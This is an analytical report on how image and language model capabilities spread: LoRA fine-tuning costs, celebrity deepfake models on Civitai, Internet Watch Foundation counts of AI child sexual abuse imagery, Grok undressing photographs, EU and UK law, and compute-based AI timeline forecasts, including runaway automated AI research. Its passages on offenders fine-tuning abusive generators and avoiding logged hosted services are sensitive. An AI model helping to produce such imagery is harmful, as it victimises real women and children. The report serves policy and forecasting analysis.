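Image-generating capability usually spreads after a developer pays for a large training run and publishes the model's parameters. Stable Diffusion's parameters came out in August 2022, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could then run the model at home. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face together had 5 million downloads a month by about the start of 2025. Black Forest Labs published its Flux model in the same way in August 2024.

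Users then fine-tune the published model. Most of them use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of the network holds a table W of 3,072 by 3,072 parameters. LoRA learns two thin tables, B (3,072 by 16) and A (16 by 3,072), and the layer then uses

W′ = W + BA

W has about 9.4 million parameters, while A and B together have 98,304, about 1% as many. The card has to store corrections and running averages only for A and B, which saves most of the memory ordinary training needs. The finished LoRA is a small file that other people can download and add to their own copy of the model.

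Hosted services remove even that step, because the company runs the model on its own computers. The user types a prompt or uploads a photograph.

| Route | Who trained the main model | What the user needs | Typical cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading open-weight generator | The user | A cluster of data-centre chips | $628,000 (*Z-Image*) |
| Train a small generator | The user, with borrowed components | One RTX 4090 for a week | $53 (*Asuka-FM*) |
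| Fine-tune a downloaded model | Its developer | A 24-gigabyte card for 15 minutes or more | $0.08 or more* |
| Run a downloaded model | Its developer | A consumer card | $0.001 an image* |
| Use a hosted service | The company or its supplier | A phone or browser | Free to a few cents an image* |

An asterisk marks a rough estimate. The fine-tuning and running costs assume an RTX 4090 at $0.33 an hour and ten seconds an image.

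Even at $53, training a small generator from scratch costs several hundred times as much as a short fine-tuning run and produces a worse model. Someone who only wants pictures has no reason to train one while better models are free to download.

### Downloadable deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute provide the best numbers on how people have used these routes to imitate real people. They collected every model variant tagged "Celebrity" by its maker on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These variants nearly always produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

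At least 80% of the variants were fine-tuned, since their makers had tagged them as LoRAs, which are made by fine-tuning. The study doesn't establish how makers produced the rest.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. There were more than 5,000 downloads per uploading account. Unless a few people were responsible for most of the downloads, the great majority of users copied what a small group had made instead of fine-tuning anything themselves.

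Cost can't have held that group back much. Training all 27,549 tagged LoRAs would have cost about $2,300 if each had taken 15 minutes on a rented RTX 4090, though many probably took longer. Users of the site tipped the makers about $1,500 in total.

In the second part of the study, the researchers labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using names and descriptions from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 29% of the Flux variants and 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Of the variants depicting identifiable people, 96% targeted women.

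Flux also offers a rough test of what determines how fast image-generating capability spreads. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai imitated real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better pictures and to cheap fine-tuning. The timing can't prove this, because other things may have changed that summer, but it is what you would expect if the spread depends on model releases. The people who uploaded these variants didn't need to be able to train a model like Flux themselves.

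For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they can't tell how many deepfakes people made with these models or how many were sexual. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "nude", while 4,998 carried "sexy". Civitai's rules forbid sexual images of real people, so makers have a reason to be vague in their tags. The count also leaves out anything people shared privately.

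### Child sexual abuse imagery

Fine-tuning is also central to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The foundation is a UK charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. Its analysts describe offenders who download open-weight models, fine-tune them and share the results. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitated known victims.

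The Internet Watch Foundation publishes several counts, which don't all change at the same rate. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

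The most recent figures cover only still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports that analysts found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number as 6,310.

| What analysts counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
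|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040* | 8,029 | – |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images | about 7,030* | 4,586* | 6,310 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

By this calculation, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Someone who followed only still images would have thought the problem was shrinking. These counts cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they also depend on where the analysts looked and what the public reported. They are good evidence that the material is common and getting more sophisticated, but they can't reliably show how much of it exists.

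Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. Under-18s in the UK can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made without AI, and nobody recorded which tools produced them.

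### Hosted tools

People who use hosted tools don't need to train a model. In the best-known case of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. They needed only an account, because xAI had already paid for the training. The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January.

Apps that do the same thing have been a problem in schools for longer. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and investigators identified 11 boys as involved. In South Korea, thousands of deepfakes of pupils, students and soldiers circulated in 2024, and more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The foundation doesn't say which models were used in these cases, but it seems very unlikely that many of the teenagers had trained one.

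By contrast, the foundation's analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums advise one another against hosted models, including Grok's image tool, because the companies that run these models can keep records. Some forums ban members who try them. The release of open weights mattered far more to this group than the arrival of easy apps, while the apps probably mattered far more to the schoolboys. Forecasters therefore have to specify which group they mean when they predict how a capability will spread.

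### Has anyone trained an abusive model from scratch?

None of these sources documents a case since 2022 in which someone trained an image generator from scratch to abuse people with it. This is limited evidence that no such cases occurred, because none of the sources was designed to look for them. The second part of the Oxford study could not have found one, since it covered only variants of two existing models. Puri also notes that reports of attacks rarely disclose which model the attacker used.

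The DeepNude app of 2019 may be an earlier case of an individual training an abusive image generator. It used a variant of pix2pix, and developers usually train a pix2pix network from scratch for each task. If DeepNude's developer did so, an individual could already afford to train a single-purpose abusive generator three years before Stable Diffusion. The fall in costs since 2022 would then have widened the range of what such a person could build, but the abuse would have been possible without it.

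### Why running a model takes so little hardware

A graphics card can run a much larger network than it can train, partly because running one takes less memory. A 24-gigabyte card has room to train only about 1.5 billion parameters, but to run a finished network it needs to hold only the parameters, and 12 billion fit at two bytes each. Developers can also round each parameter to half a byte, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The same card can then hold more than 30 billion parameters and still have room for the network's working data.

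The difference in computing work is much larger. Consider a language model with 32 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An RTX 4090 running at 75% of its rated speed would need about 490 years for that. Producing a token from the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes

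2 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP

The card could do this arithmetic in less than half a second, but it also has to read all 16 gigabytes of rounded parameters from memory for each token. At about a terabyte a second, this takes roughly 16 seconds for the whole answer.

The developer pays to train a model once, and each user pays only to generate the images they want. An individual can therefore run a model on a home computer even if training it would cost far more than they could afford.

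### How long language models take to spread

Capable language models have also spread to consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming card, such as an RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The delay depends on the test. In Epoch's data, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from April 2024, scored 33% on a set of hard science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%, so Phi-3 had caught up in ten months. But Phi-3 was still well behind GPT-4 in a ranking based on which answers people preferred (1,201 points to 1,275). Google's Gemma 2 27B passed GPT-4 on that ranking in June 2024, after a year. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

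The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, though most are far too big for a gaming card. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

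Other estimates of the lag between open and closed models are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model at the time was considerably stronger than either. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

These lags have depended on how soon some well-funded developer caught up and decided to publish, so they can change. The lag for cyber tasks, for example, might grow if developers became more reluctant to release models that are good at them.

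### Dating the spread

The table applies the lags to a capability that first appears in a closed model in January 2027 and takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The last three rows use the earlier estimates of when an individual with one RTX 4090 could train such a model in a year.

| How an individual gets it | Delay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, on rented chips | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Open-weight model on one gaming card | 6–12 months | July 2027 to January 2028 |
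| Own training, compute needed falls 60× a year | 1.9 years | Late 2028 |
| Own training, falls 10× a year | 3.4 years | Mid-2030 |
| Own training, falls 3× a year | 7.1 years | Early 2034 |

Even at the fastest rate of decline in training costs, people can download a capable image generator before they can afford to train one. If costs fall 3× a year, they can download it more than six years earlier. A forecaster who used training costs to date the spread would therefore be far too late, and would do better to track which developers publish their weights, how far those developers are behind the leading ones, and how large the published models are.

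Running costs can also matter. Making a fake photograph costs a fraction of a cent, but a long task with many attempts could cost thousands of dollars when a model can first do it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, but that the price of any given level of performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI reports that the price per token at equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, a slower but still fast decline.

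A task that costs $10,000 in 2027 would cost $10 after about four years if the price falls 5× a year, and after three years if it falls 10×. Companies set these prices, so part of the fall comes from competition and might not continue. For capabilities that need a lot of running time, the price could still be a better guide than the release of the weights to when ordinary users get them.

### If leaders stop publishing

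The table is based on the assumption that someone will keep publishing strong models. If every capable developer stopped, the models already in circulation would remain, but new capabilities would no longer be available to download. Anyone the hosted services turned away would have to steal a model or train one to get them. The last three rows would then be the relevant ones, and falling training costs would matter as much as people who worry about the access effect say.

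A complete stop would be hard to achieve, because one publisher is enough. Suppose each developer able to train a model with some capability has a 5% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. With three such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With 30 developers, it is about 79%.

Cheaper training increases the number of possible publishers, so training costs affect the spread even while people download their models. The costs that matter most here are those facing a medium-sized company or a university. At *Asuka-FM*'s price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $8 million, though a real run of that size would probably cost more because it needs linked data-centre chips. If the compute needed fell 3× a year, the same capability would cost less than $1 million after two years. Many organisations could afford that, while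 an individual with one graphics card would still have to wait another five years.

Developers could also keep publishing their models but leave dangerous material out of the training data. Image models are a discouraging precedent. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers of open models can't completely prevent deepfakes, because fine-tuning is so effective and needs only a few dozen pictures. Most people's photographs are easy to find, but the data needed to restore a missing skill in, say, virology might be scarce or secret, so filtering could work better there than it has against fake pictures of celebrities.

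### The EU's ban on abusive imagery

The EU's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers the supply and use of AI systems, however developers trained them. It applies equally to a model that cost $600,000 to train, a LoRA that cost eight cents and an app that somebody else runs. A training compute threshold would have been useless here, because fifteen minutes of fine-tuning on an RTX 4090 takes at most 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/670,000 of the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models.

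British law goes further in targeting the models themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, and The Free Press Journal reports a maximum sentence of five years for developing one. In March 2026 the foundation reported that no US federal law explicitly criminalised such generators, and that EU institutions were still negotiating a separate directive that would.

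How well these rules work depends partly on the sites that distribute models. Civitai has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed to produce realistic pictures of children. Yet the site hosted more than 34,000 variants that imitated real people. Its policy prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, but not models that users could download and use to make such pictures.

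## What timeline forecasts do with an efficiency estimate

Many forecasters predict when AI will gain a new capability by estimating when someone will have enough effective compute to train a model that has it. One input to that estimate is how fast training gets more efficient, so the falling cost of training image generators could affect these forecasts directly.

### The calculation

Let R be the effective compute that a capability needs and L the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Let c and e be the yearly growth in training compute and in efficiency. The wait is then

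years = ln(R / L) / ln(c × e)

Suppose a capability needs 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute, counted with today's methods. This figure is made up, and nobody knows the real one for any dangerous capability. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so effective compute has to grow 2,000-fold. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and reaches 10³⁰ FLOP in 2.8 years.

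| Efficiency growth per year | Wait if compute grows 5× a year | Wait if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (leader that gains only from new methods) | 3.2 years | 9.6 years |
| 3× | 2.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 4.8× (image generators) | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

Replacing the 3× efficiency estimate with the image-generator rate brings the forecast date forward by only five months if compute keeps growing, but by two years if compute stops growing.

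Growth in compute and growth in efficiency add up on a logarithmic scale. Compute growing 5× a year contributes 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, while efficiency contributes 0.48 if it grows 3× a year and 1.0 if it grows 10×. Going from 3× to 10× therefore raises the total from 1.18 to 1.70 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of less than half. If compute doesn't grow, the same change more than doubles the pace.

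An error in the requirement can matter more than an error in the rate. Making the requirement ten times as large adds ten months at 3×, about the same delay as assuming 3× instead of 10×. Forecasters' uncertainty about the requirement spans far more than a factor of ten. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers requirements for human-level AI from 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ FLOP and above. At 15× a year, those eight orders of magnitude take almost seven years.

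Davidson measures compute in "2020-FLOP", meaning FLOP used with 2020 methods, so in his kind of calculation the efficiency rate affects both how fast effective compute will grow and how much a recent training run is already worth. A summary from Open Philanthropy gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. On that basis, Grok 4's run was worth 5 × 10²⁷ 2020-FLOP, and a target of 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP would be two years away if effective compute grew 15× a year. But if efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, the run would be worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ 2020-FLOP, and the target would be nine months away. A forecaster who compares a target from an old report with the raw FLOP of a new model will therefore get a date that is too late.

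Forecasters can also easily leave out part of the progress or count it twice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies compute growth of 4.5× a year by efficiency growth of 3× a year to get effective compute growth of more than 10× a year. It then multiplies by a further 3× for post-training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, for a total of more than 30×. The two factors of 3 make 9×, which is close to the 10× that Epoch AI's reviewer guessed for all software progress. A forecaster who started from that 10× and multiplied it by Anthropic's 3× would count post-training twice.

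### What Cotra took from image recognition

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of this kind, a report on "biological anchors" that used a rate from image models. She estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with quantities such as the computing done by a human brain. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. She also used another researcher's summary of a 2013 study of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years.

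Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes Cotra's reasons. Labelling photographs is a narrow problem with a clear test, so researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come from methods developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

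Davidson's report makes it possible to see how much the choice mattered. He writes the growth of effective compute as a sum:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in efficiency

These growth rates are continuous, so they add. In Cotra's best guess, each was initially about 28%, totaling 84%, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, a gain of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years. She assumed that spending would grow at only 3% a year once it reached 1% of US GDP, and the same gain would then take 15 years.

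Suppose spending and FLOP per dollar keep growing at 28% and only the efficiency rate changes:

| Efficiency growth per year | Years to gain four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's adjusted rate) | 11 |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | 8.5 |
| 3× | 5.6 |
| 4.8× (image generators) | 4.3 |

Cotra's caution added about two and a half years. Using 3×, close to the usual estimate for language models, would have halved the wait.

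In a retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, identifies the estimate of efficiency growth as the main error in Cotra's forecast. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Both had come fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but they had assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, and Epoch's figure was 200% (a tripling each year). When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

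That rerun changed the growth in compute as well as the growth in efficiency, so efficiency can't account for all 13 years. Alexander's totals also need some care, because he writes that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while the growth rates that Davidson attributes to Cotra come to only 2.3×. It is also too early to know whether the earlier date, 2030, is correct.

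Forecasts that use image generators the way Cotra used image recognition could repeat her error. Her rate was too slow partly because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and following a basic prompt is also a fairly easy target for an image generator. But *Asuka-FM*'s rate is too fast for a leading developer because it relies on borrowed captions and components. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

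### Davidson's takeoff model

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Cotra had assumed a rate of efficiency growth. Davidson instead calculated one from the amount of research and a number r, which represents the returns to research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Davidson estimated r in three steps.

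1. Hernandez and Brown's record gives efficiency growth of 52% a year (continuous).
2. Investment in computer-vision research, based on counts of the people publishing papers, grew by about 20% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives an r of roughly 2.5.
3. Davidson halved this to 1.25, to stay consistent with Cotra's adjustment.

He then guessed that once governments and companies recognised the value of advanced AI, research investment would grow by 25% a year. Efficiency would therefore grow by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, which is about 1.4× a year.

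Both numbers in the original ratio thus came from image recognition, and the final figure depends on a judgement about how well that field represents the rest of AI. Davidson notes that researchers may choose to measure progress where it is fastest, which supports the lower figure. But he had heard that language models were improving faster than image recognition, and some methods seemed to save more on large training runs, which supports a higher one.

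Davidson estimates that using an r of 2.5, rather than half that, would bring human-level AI about three years closer and make the final stage faster. In his simulations, he varied r from 0.8 to 5.

Research input is as hard to measure as efficiency. The same method of counting authors gave growth of 36% a year for language research and 42% for research on graphs (networks of connected items). Dividing Hernandez and Brown's 52% by the language figure would give an r of 1.4 before any adjustment. Davidson himself doubted these figures, because counting authors is a poor way to measure how many people work on a subject full time.

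According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model both take their compute requirement from the biological anchors method, then add the effect of AI doing part of the research on chips and software.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a simpler model, the Direct Approach, which also began with image recognition. It estimates how much training compute a language model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. A model trained with more compute predicts text better, so a human judge needs to read more of its output to tell the difference. Epoch's researchers treated the estimate as roughly an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI.

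Three numbers describe efficiency in this model. The baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5×). A "domain transfer multiplier" adjusts it for the difference between vision and the systems that could transform the economy. A limit on total improvement slows progress as methods approach the best possible.

To choose the multiplier, a forecaster has to judge whether savings on image models carry over to language models. Epoch's researchers took it from a poll of their own staff. Its median in the published specification is about 0.66, so the typical respondent seems to have expected slower progress than in vision. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.66 gives 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.8×.

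However, the specification draws the baseline from a distribution with a mean of 0.55, instead of the main text's 0.4. The distribution's 80% range, 0.35 to 0.75, is the same one Epoch used before July 2023, when it switched to the computer-vision estimate. The specification's growth rate for spending also matches an earlier version. The appendix therefore probably describes old settings, and anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get efficiency growth of about 2.3× a year instead of 1.8×.

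With its default settings, Epoch's model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch's researchers warned that these figures didn't represent their overall views. The model extends past trends and assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as a large enough training run is possible.

Using the rate for image generators in this model would replace the baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with 0.68, or 4.8×. With the same multiplier, efficiency would grow by 2.8× a year. But that multiplier came from people thinking about image recognition. Generators need their own, which should probably be lower because so much of their saving came from borrowed work.

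### Has any forecaster used image generators?

None of the models discussed here uses the cost of training image generators as an input. They are among the best-known forecasts based on compute, but less prominent forecasts, or companies' internal ones, may include it. Cheap image generators could also have influenced a forecaster who didn't put a number on their effect.

The closest published case again involves image recognition. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted events that might threaten humanity. Eighty of them were forecasters with strong records, and most of the rest were experts on catastrophic risk. One question was how much more efficient training on ImageNet would be by 2024 and 2030 than it had been for AlexNet. Rose Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into a halving time and entered it into Cotra's model, along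 with the forecasters' predictions for spending and hardware prices.

Using the inputs from the forecasters with strong records, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given about 46% by 2050. Hadshar also slowed the ImageNet rate for more general tasks, as Cotra had done, but this made little difference to the results. In a survey after the tournament, the same forecasters gave later dates than the model had produced from their inputs, so they evidently disagreed with some other part of the model.

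Other forecasters now rely less on a compute requirement. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, pays more attention to time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Alexander reports its guess that AI will begin to seriously improve itself when agents can handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. Such a forecast starts from what agents can do today, so an error in the estimated cost of reaching an older capability affects it less. Training efficiency still affects the forecast date, but only indirectly, through how fast the horizon grows.

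### When compute slows down

The right-hand column of the first table assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute. If compute grows more slowly, efficiency should improve more slowly too.

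Their model has two parts. An agent's time horizon depends on effective training compute. Efficiency grows according to a standard economic model of research, and after a short adjustment period

growth in efficiency = (λ / β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If companies keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of efficiency.

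In the illustrative case, efficiency grows 3× a year and compute grows 5×, so λ / β is about 0.68. If compute growth slows to 2× a year, efficiency growth falls to 2^0.68, or about 1.6× a year.

| Efficiency growth before the slowdown | Wait if efficiency is unaffected | Wait if efficiency slows as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 4.8× | 3.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 10× | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

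If compute stopped growing, efficiency would still improve in this model, but the yearly percentage gain would shrink toward zero. So if Whitfill and colleagues are right, the waits of 3.3 to 9.6 years in the first table are too short.

The researchers tested a prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. Their model predicts that time horizon plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should form a straight line with the same slope in each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% once the researchers corrected for some models having been trained on more text than was ideal for their size. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families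 and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

They then used OpenAI's reported spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete half of one-month tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete 80% would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for the more reliable agents because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. These dates also depend on METR's seven-month doubling time, and a faster trend would bring them forward.

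The most debatable assumption is that only experimental compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which the number of researchers matters too. In that version, a slowdown in compute does less harm to efficiency, provided the number of researchers keeps growing as fast as before.

We can't determine from the record of image generators how efficiency would respond to a slowdown, because the small groups borrowed from companies whose compute was growing quickly throughout.

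### If AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues' assumption also excludes a feedback loop that worries many forecasters. If AI systems could do AI research, an efficiency gain would let a company run more or better automated researchers on the same chips. Those researchers would find further efficiency gains, and progress could speed up without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this feedback against diminishing returns, since researchers usually find the easy improvements first.

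Davidson's report includes an estimate of how fast this might start. He guesses that about 20,000 good human researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, or once per 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all the research, he expects each doubling to take about 100 times as much effort, or 4 million researcher-years. If training the first such system took 10³² 2020-FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same chips could then run about 100 million copies. Davidson says the first doubling would take about a month, though his numbers work out to about two weeks. He treats these numbers as a rough guide and expects a shortage of compute for experiments to become important at around that speed.

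Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, the returns to research. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total research effort makes training four times as efficient. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a fixed stock of chips on which AI does all the research. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, and growth accelerates without limit if and only if r is greater than 1.

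The threshold follows from two effects. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before it. But after each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 when r is above 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
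|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

With an r of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first three and a half years. That can't happen, since training efficiency must have some limit, but a few years of such growth could still be enormously important. With an r of 0.5, progress soon becomes very slow even though AI does all the work.

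Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress. Many are based on efficiency growing about 3× a year. If the true rate is closer to 10×, the same amount of research produced more progress, and r should be several times higher.

The main objection is that these estimates attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs, including much of the efficiency gain from transformers. If the measured r is 2, but 60% of the measured progress came from using known methods at a larger scale, the returns to research itself would be only 0.8, which is below the threshold. A company with a fixed stock of chips could have millions of automated researchers and still be unable to repeat the gains of the past decade.

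Automated researchers might get around this by finding methods that help a great deal without more compute, or by building better training data, which may depend less on the size of the run. The review's author thinks such methods are probably hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already. After the review, he thought runaway progress was less likely than he had before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a single year.

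Cheap image experiments are unlikely to narrow that disagreement much, because the gains in question appear only in large training runs. Small tests can also make a change look more useful than it is at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small runs but not in large ones.
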